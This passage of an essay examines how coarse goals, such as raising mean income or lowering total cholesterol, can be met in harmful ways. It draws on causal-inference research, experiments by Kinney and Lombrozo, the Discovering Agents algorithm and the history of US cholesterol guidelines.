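Suppose the council sets the goal of raising the mean, the treasurer gives everything to the richest household, and the council complains that this wasn't what it meant. A scientist in that position would have grounds to object. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine that Sofia, who believes that A causes B, asks Omar to intervene and set B to 5. Omar gets B to 5 but also fixes A at 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. She can object because, in her model, an intervention on B leaves A's distribution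 unchanged. The goal of making B equal 5 includes no such condition, so Omar has already met it, just as the treasurer has met the goal of raising the mean.

### What people accept when the details don't matter

In conversation, people often take a goal to mean more than its literal words. Experiments on causal claims give some evidence of what a speaker takes for granted when she leaves out a detail. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, asked people to rate coarse and detailed summaries of the same results. In one story, an insect called the Bricofly develops blue wings when its larvae are raised in a warm tank. Blue wings develop in 70% of larvae in a warm, dry tank and 1% in a cold tank. For a warm, humid tank, each participant was given a figure of 70%, 85% or 98%.

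When humidity made no difference, people gave "a warm tank causes blue wings" a higher average rating than "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings". About 36% of the participants who saw equal figures for the dry and humid tanks strictly preferred the coarse claim, which leaves out humidity. This share fell to 21% when the figure for the humid tank was 85%, and to 10% when it was 98%. In a second experiment, where the figure for the dry tank was 55% and participants rated the coarse claim first, the corresponding shares were 39%, 10% and 2%.

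People thought the detailed claim was better when humidity mattered, but average ratings of the coarse claim stayed positive throughout. This fits the fact that a warm tank greatly increased the chance of blue wings whether it was humid or dry.

The fourth experiment is more relevant to goals because participants had to make a decision. They had to stock a pharmacy with medicines that relieved headaches in at least a certain percentage of patients. Type-2 Reptol worked for 70%, and Type-1 Reptol for 85% or 98%. With a threshold of 50%, both types qualified, and people rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type-1 Reptol. With a threshold of 80%, only Type-1 qualified, and they clearly preferred the claim that specified the type. The data about the medicines were the same in both cases, but the type mattered to the decision only at the 80% threshold.

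These ratings fit "every way is good" better than "some way is good". Participants rated the coarse claim well when both types of Reptol met the threshold and lower when only one did. They also don't seem to have judged Reptol by the average of its two types. That average was 84% when Type-1 worked for 98% of patients, above the 80% threshold, and 77.5% when Type-1 worked for 85%, below the threshold. Someone who judged by the average should have liked the coarse claim relatively more in the 98% condition, but the preference for the detailed claim was stronger there.

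This inference is tentative, because Kinney and Lombrozo weren't testing it. Their participants had to decide about each medicine separately, which may have encouraged them to check every type. The preference for the detailed claim could also have grown because Type-1 Reptol had become more effective. Kinney and Lombrozo also analysed the answers of only 372 people, after excluding 408 who failed the comprehension checks, although they report that the pattern was similar when they included everyone.

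People might only have been judging what would be worth telling a colleague, so in the fifth experiment 400 people wrote their own summaries of what they had learned. These were again coarser when the detail didn't matter to the decision.

Kinney and Lombrozo measure how much a missing detail matters by the difference it would make to the best available choice. In the village, suppose there is a 25% chance that a rise in the mean would go to the nine poorer households. A council that doesn't know who would gain should choose the transfer, which lifts four households out of poverty. A council that could find out first would raise the mean if the nine would gain and make the transfer otherwise, lifting an average of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.25 households out of poverty. The detail is therefore worth 1.25 households. If the only alternative to raising the mean were doing nothing, the detail would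 be worth nothing to this council, because raising the mean would never leave more households poor.

A listener who hears "we should raise mean income" may infer that the speaker doesn't think it matters who gets the money. The listener could be wrong, because the speaker may have assumed that everyone would share the gain, or may not have thought about who would get it. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, suggest that the level of detail in a causal claim can reveal a speaker's values. For example, someone who says that living in an affluent neighbourhood with many children increases bicycle purchases may seem to give more importance to affluence than someone who mentions only the children. Similarly, a councillor who talks only about mean income may seem not to care about poverty.

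These experiments provide less evidence about harmful realizations, because none of their examples resembled the cholesterol case, where one realization helps and another harms. Warm tanks promoted blue wings at either humidity, and both types of Reptol relieved headaches. The experiments also concern general causal claims, and people may want more detail about single events. Kinney and Lombrozo cite a study by Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred concrete explanations of single events even when the extra detail didn't help predict them. A plan for one village's income next year may be closer to a single event than to a general causal claim.

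A goal can also affect which details people look at. *Learning what matters* (Shin and Gerstenberg, 2023) proposes that people build causal models to suit the task and leave out what doesn't matter to it. In an experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), people learning how the properties of flasks worked chose at each step how finely to observe them. They chose the medium level 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. They tended to start with fine observations and move to the medium level, which was detailed enough for the goal.

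Tracking only what a goal requires is efficient if the goal includes everything that matters. A treasurer whose goal is a mean income of 21 needs to watch only the village's total income. If she drops the ten separate incomes because her task doesn't require them, she can no longer tell whether anyone is still poor.

### Detecting what an agent wants

The ambiguity also makes it harder to find out from the outside what someone's goal is. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* starts from the cholesterol example and reaches this problem through Discovering Agents, an algorithm that looks for agents in a system by intervening on its variables and checking what changes. The algorithm then labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which are what the decisions aim at.

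A variable counts as a utility only if the decision still responds to changes in it after the investigator cuts off its effects on everything else. If the decision stops responding, the agent wanted the variable only for those effects. In the post's example, the algorithm correctly finds two agents in an actor-critic system, a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them.

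The algorithm relies on someone having already supplied variables that divide neatly into decisions and utilities, but a real program consists of a huge number of small computations. To change a utility as the algorithm requires, an investigator has to know which numbers inside the program's network to change, and by how much. Different changes could give the utility the same new value but affect the decisions differently, just as different diets can give the same total cholesterol.

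The post's answer is to require the high-level model to be an exact transformation of the underlying computation, in the sense of Rubenstein and colleagues. The lower-level model then needs a justification too, but the post suggests that in practice this chain can stop at models people already trust, such as physics or the computation itself.

The village shows why the test for utilities is especially vulnerable. The test tries to distinguish wanting something for itself from wanting it as a means, and that distinction determines whether the realization matters. To find out whether a councillor values mean income for itself, an investigator should change the mean, block its effects, and see whether her decisions still respond. But he can't block poverty this way, because it isn't an effect of the mean. Both depend on the same ten incomes. Suppose the councillor cares only about poverty. If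 he raises the mean by giving money to the richest household, she won't respond, and he will conclude that the mean is not her goal. If he raises it by sharing money among the other nine, she will respond, and he may conclude that it is. This example is an inference, not a reported failure of the algorithm.

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen commented on the post that he, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald had written a preprint that examined the question in depth but did not answer it. He considers the problem one of the main reasons Pearl's framework will probably not be a good mathematical framework for agency. A second commenter disagreed that the problem is specific to Pearl's framework. They argued that it affects any statement of the form "if X were the case, Y would be the case", because X could be the case in many possible worlds and there is no principled way to decide how much weight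 to give each world.

The second comment is right that the problem doesn't depend on causal graphs. "If the mean were 21, fewer households would be poor" is ambiguous in ordinary English. Jeffrey's rule weights each way the mean could be 21 by someone's probability for it, but a councillor and a treasurer can reasonably assign different probabilities.

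## Ways to restate the goal, and how fine to go

People who set a coarse goal can restate it so that fewer of the ways of meeting it are bad. For causal research, Dong recommends replacing a badly heterogeneous variable with its components. Applying that advice to goals is an inference, as are the other four remedies discussed here, although the history of cholesterol treatment contains versions of most of them.

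### Changing what the goal is about

A doctor who wants to bring a patient's total cholesterol down to 180 could aim for an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 60. That specifies which realization of the total she wants, but she now has two targets, and a treatment may help with one and hurt the other. Suppose drug A lowers LDL by 20 and HDL by 5, while drug B lowers LDL by 10 and leaves HDL alone. If the risk of heart disease rises with 2 × LDL − HDL, drug A lowers that score by 35 and drug B by 20. If it rises with LDL − 3 × HDL, drug A lowers the score by 5 and drug B by 10. The doctor can't choose between the drugs until she knows how much HDL affects the risk relative to LDL.

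Replacing a variable with its components also fails if people are wrong about what a component does. Someone who replaced the goal "lower total cholesterol" with "lower LDL" and "raise HDL" would have welcomed torcetrapib, which did both but increased deaths. A component may itself be too coarse, as LDL cholesterol may be.

The doctor could avoid these problems by aiming to reduce heart attacks. No drug could then meet her goal just by improving a blood test. But heart attacks are too rare and take too long to occur to guide the treatment of individual patients. A doctor with 100 patients like those in the FOURIER trial could expect a PCSK9 inhibitor to prevent about 1.5 cardiovascular events, and chance alone would typically move the number of events up or down by about 3. She can measure a change in LDL, however, within weeks. A health service with a million patients could more easily aim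 to reduce heart attacks.

The outcome can also be too coarse. Dong cites Dean Hamer and colleagues, who criticized a genetic study for classifying people as homosexual if they had ever had sex with someone of the same sex. The resulting group was so mixed that its associations with genes could mislead. The outcome "cardiovascular events" has a similar problem if it covers both mild heart attacks and fatal strokes, because a drug could reduce the number of events without saving any lives.

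### Restricting how people may reach the goal

Another remedy is to keep the goal and name the permitted means, as in "lower LDL with a statin". The doctor can then rely on trials of statins without assuming that every way of lowering LDL has the same effect. Restricting the allowed interventions in a formal model serves the same purpose. But she loses flexibility, because some patients can't tolerate statins and a better drug may appear next year. The named means may also leave important details open, such as the dose.

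Limits on the components leave more freedom. The village council could aim for a mean income of €21,000 with no household below €11,000, which would rule out giving all the extra money to the richest household. The council doesn't have to decide exactly who gets what, but it must think of the right limits and check them. It could also set limits that can't all be met. If it required the nine poorer households to reach €11,200 and nobody to lose money, those nine would need another €10,800, but raising the mean to €21,000 provides only €10,000.

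The strictest remedy is to accept a goal only if the worst permitted realization would be acceptable. This suits a council or doctor who can't predict how someone else will carry out the goal, because it doesn't require probabilities for the different realizations. In Spirtes and Scheines's model, "set total cholesterol to medium" fails because the risk of heart disease is 0.8 under the worst realization, compared with 0.484 if nobody intervenes. The goal passes if, under every permitted diet, at most half of people have high LDL and low HDL, because the risk is then at most 0.45.

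The result depends on which diets are on the list. Adding one diet that leaves 60% of people with high LDL would raise the worst risk to 0.52, so the goal would fail even if hardly anyone used that diet. A list can also give false reassurance if someone has misjudged one of the permitted methods, or if people use a method that isn't on it.

### Changes in the cholesterol guidelines

In 1988, the first treatment report of the US National Cholesterol Education Program used total cholesterol for screening but based most treatment decisions on LDL. Total cholesterol was easier to measure, but a high total could come from high HDL, which doctors then regarded as protective. Basing treatment on LDL was an example of the first remedy, replacing a sum with the component that seemed to do the harm. Later reports set lower LDL targets for patients at higher risk.

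In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association stopped recommending numerical LDL targets. Their guideline instead told doctors which patients should take a statin and at what intensity, where "high intensity" meant a dose expected to lower LDL by about half. The panel made the change mainly because most trials had tested fixed statin doses rather than adjusting treatment to reach a particular LDL level. It also worried that doctors who aimed for a target would give too little statin to patients already near it and add unproven drugs for patients who could not reach it.

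With this change, the goal specified how to lower LDL. The advantage is clearest for niacin, which lowered LDL in the AIM-HIGH trial without reducing cardiovascular events. A doctor with an LDL target had a reason to prescribe niacin, whereas a doctor following the 2013 guideline had much less reason to. The disadvantage was that the guideline gave doctors no number for deciding when a patient on a full dose of statin needed something more.

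Numbers partly returned in 2018, as thresholds for adding a second drug. For example, doctors could add ezetimibe, which reduces cholesterol absorption from the gut, if a patient's initially very high LDL was still at least 100 mg/dL on the highest statin dose she could tolerate. A doctor can use such a threshold to decide when to consider another drug, but she doesn't have to keep adding drugs until LDL falls below it.

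*Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) brought back explicit goals and kept the percentage reductions. The table compares its advice with that of the 2018 guideline for three groups of patients. Non-HDL cholesterol is total cholesterol minus HDL, and all levels are in mg/dL.

| Patients | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–75 with diabetes | Moderate-intensity statin | The same, to lower LDL by 30–49%, with LDL below 100 and non-HDL below 130 |
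| Diabetes and several other risk factors | High-intensity statin, to lower LDL by at least 50% | The same, with LDL below 70 and non-HDL below 100 |
| Existing cardiovascular disease, not at very high risk | High-intensity statin, to lower LDL by at least 50% | The same, with LDL below 70 and non-HDL below 100 |

The percentage and the level prevent different mistakes. A patient who starts with an LDL of 200 can halve it and still be at 100, well above a goal of 70. A patient who starts at 80 can get below 70 with a reduction of about 14%, and a treatment much weaker than the one tested in trials might achieve that.

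For patients with cardiovascular disease at very high risk, the 2026 American goal is an LDL below 55 and non-HDL below 85. ReachMD lists the same LDL goal for these patients in the European guidance of 2024 and 2025, and describes the American change as a move towards the European approach.

Numerical goals are safer now than in 2013, probably because doctors have more drugs that both lower LDL and prevent cardiovascular events. Blumenthal and colleagues cite large trials of two antibodies against PCSK9 and of bempedoic acid, which slows cholesterol production at an earlier step than statins do. But these drugs, like statins and ezetimibe, all increase the liver's LDL receptors, so their success is weaker evidence that a drug that lowers LDL in some other way would also prevent cardiovascular events.

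The guideline also restricts how doctors lower LDL, naming the drugs to add to a statin and advising against dietary supplements. The stated purpose varies by drug, a difference that the numerical goals don't show. For very-high-risk patients, the stated purpose of adding ezetimibe, a PCSK9 antibody or bempedoic acid is to reach the LDL goal and reduce the risk of cardiovascular events. For inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9, the stated purpose is only to reach the goal. The guideline reserves inclisiran for patients who can't tolerate or obtain the antibodies, or who strongly prefer less frequent doses.

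### Particle number and the limits of finer tests

The second number in each goal, non-HDL cholesterol, covers LDL and every other kind of particle that damages arteries. It is coarser than LDL, but Blumenthal and colleagues report that it predicts cardiovascular disease better. Replacing a sum with one of its components can lose information if the other components matter. Measuring non-HDL cholesterol also costs nothing extra, because a standard blood test already measures total cholesterol and HDL.

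Laboratories usually estimate LDL. A centrifuge gives the most accurate measurement, but most laboratories don't offer it because it is slow and expensive. The traditional Friedewald equation subtracts HDL and a fifth of the triglycerides, another kind of blood fat, from total cholesterol. If a patient's total is 200, her HDL 50 and her triglycerides 150, her estimated LDL is 200 − 50 − 30 = 120. The equation is less accurate when triglycerides are high or LDL is low, and the new goals put many patients in the low range. The guideline therefore recommends two newer equations over Friedewald.

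The guideline treats apoB, which measures particle number, as secondary to LDL and non-HDL. Once a patient has reached her LDL or non-HDL goal, her doctor can measure apoB to decide whether she needs more treatment, especially if she has cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes or high triglycerides. These patients are more likely to have many particles that each carry little cholesterol, so their LDL can look satisfactory while their apoB remains high. This resembles the remedy of keeping the coarse goal and adding a limit on a component.

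Blumenthal and colleagues justify the test mainly on the grounds that apoB predicts risk more accurately when the two measures disagree. In one study of people without cardiovascular disease, several blood fats predicted heart attacks when the investigators analysed them separately, but only apoB did when they analysed them together. An increase of one standard deviation in apoB was associated with a 27% higher rate of heart attacks. This evidence about prediction doesn't by itself show that treating patients to an apoB goal would save more lives.

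Laboratories can also report the size and density of LDL particles, but the guideline advises against using these tests routinely to estimate risk or decide when to start treatment. Most of the results don't improve decisions much beyond the standard test, apoB and lipoprotein(a). Methods differ between laboratories, doctors may get more information than they can use, and it is unclear which patients would benefit. The guideline reserves the tests for cases where the result is likely to change the treatment.

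Even without them, the guideline is complicated. A *Circulation* editorial, *The 2026 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Multisociety Guideline* (2026), has "More Precise-But More Complicated" in its subtitle. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026), the guideline's chair and vice-chair, Blumenthal and Morris, already want to simplify part of it by giving every patient with cardiovascular disease the same LDL goal of below 55. They argue that a recent trial, VESALIUS-CV, blurs the distinction between risk categories.

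### Where refinement should stop

One can always make a goal more specific. Hernán wrote in 2016 that specifying versions of a treatment "never ends", and that "Version #1,000,000 would be very long but still imprecise." *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, which quotes him, gives the example of a child who does homework. One could specify that she does it with her mother, then in the morning, and eventually with Jane Doe at 12:39 pm on 20 June 2025.

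Hernán's remark rules out complete precision as a standard, but it doesn't imply that every goal is hopelessly vague. On VanderWeele's definition, a description can omit any detail that makes no difference to the outcome. If homework at 12:39 has the same effect as homework at 12:40, the description doesn't need to specify the minute.

*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* proposes that investigators use the most aggregated description that has no hidden versions, meaning that different versions of the same description would not lead to different outcomes. If a coarse description meets this condition, every finer one does too, so the assumption is always safer for a finer description. But finer descriptions also make it harder to find useful comparisons, which is the reason to stop early.

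Suppose a child can do any combination of homework, music and sport, including none of them. To learn what one more activity does, the most useful comparison is between children who differ only by that activity, such as those who do homework and music and those who do only homework. Comparing children who do homework and music with children who do only sport mixes the effect of adding an activity with the effect of replacing sport with other activities. With three activities, there are 15 ways to pair a set of activities with a set that has one fewer, and in 12 of them the sets differ only by the added activity. With ten activities, there are 167,960 pairs, and only 5,120 of them, or about 3%, differ in this way.

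The paper illustrates this trade-off with data on 214 American children and four kinds of activity, measured in half-hours per week. It makes no causal claim about the results. When the investigators compared children only by total time, each extra half-hour was associated with social and behavioural skills 0.040 standard deviations lower. When they kept only the useful comparisons, the difference was 0.087. This made the question clearer but the estimate less precise. The standard error rose from 0.035 to 0.063, and there were no useful comparisons between 2.5 and 3 hours.

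The paper suggests testing whether a description is too coarse by comparing groups of people who have the same total but different components. If the groups are otherwise alike and the components have no hidden versions of their own, a difference in average outcomes means that the total has hidden versions. The test requires data on the components.

The test is a poor stopping rule on its own, because its result depends on the amount of data. Suppose two realizations carry risks of 0.30 and 0.31. A trial with 1,000 people in each group has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it would probably miss the difference, and the investigators could keep the coarse variable. A trial with 100,000 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.2 points and would almost certainly detect the difference. The investigators would then have to use a finer variable, although the difference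 might not matter to anyone.

Dong's approach avoids this by weighing the ambiguity of a variable against its advantages, such as ease of measurement. A difference of one percentage point may be worth accepting to avoid an expensive test, but a difference of 70 points is not. The drawback is that reasonable people can weigh these differently.

Choosing how much detail to include is easier when people know what decision they face. Rischel and Weichwald point out that if people know what task a simplified model is for, they can judge it by the actions it recommends, without measuring how closely it resembles a more detailed model. For goals, this suggests refining a description until more detail wouldn't change what anyone should do by enough to justify adding it. The guideline's advice on tests of particle size follows much the same rule. The rule is less helpful when people set a goal for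 years ahead, because they don't yet know which choices they will face.

### Goals that depend on several outcomes

A variable can be fine enough to predict one outcome but too coarse for a goal that depends on several. This is an inference from Dong's point that a variable may have a well-defined effect on one outcome but not on another. Dong is concerned with causal studies, which usually examine one effect at a time, whereas a patient experiences all the effects of her treatment.

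Suppose two drugs lower LDL by the same amount, and each prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. One drug also causes 6 cases of diabetes, and the other prevents 7. The figures are invented, but the directions of the effects match those in trials of statins and CETP inhibitors. A doctor can predict how many heart attacks each drug prevents from the fall in LDL alone. But if her goal is to keep her patients healthy, "lower LDL" doesn't specify which drug to use, and the choice changes the number of diabetes cases by 13.

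Whether that makes LDL too coarse depends on the choice she faces. If she thinks a heart attack is at least as bad as a case of diabetes, either drug is better than none, so LDL is fine-grained enough for deciding whether to treat, but not for choosing which drug to use.

Two realizations are interchangeable for a goal if they have the same effect on every outcome the goal depends on. Each outcome may require a different distinction between realizations. If three outcomes each require a separate yes-or-no distinction, there may be eight kinds of realization to tell apart, and with ten outcomes there may be 1,024. Differences can sometimes cancel. For example, one realization may cause slightly more heart disease but slightly less diabetes than another, and a patient may regard the two results as equally good. Another patient might not, so a description that is fine enough for the first patient's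 goal could be too coarse for the second's.

Evidence that a coarse variable is adequate for one outcome therefore doesn't carry over to the others. Doctors knew that statins prevented heart attacks well before pooled trials gave a precise estimate of how many extra cases of diabetes they cause. Someone who wants to keep a simple goal can measure the other outcomes directly instead of looking for every detail that might affect them. A doctor can adjust the dose based on LDL and also test her patients' blood sugar once a year, which may reveal diabetes even if nobody knows how the drug causes it.
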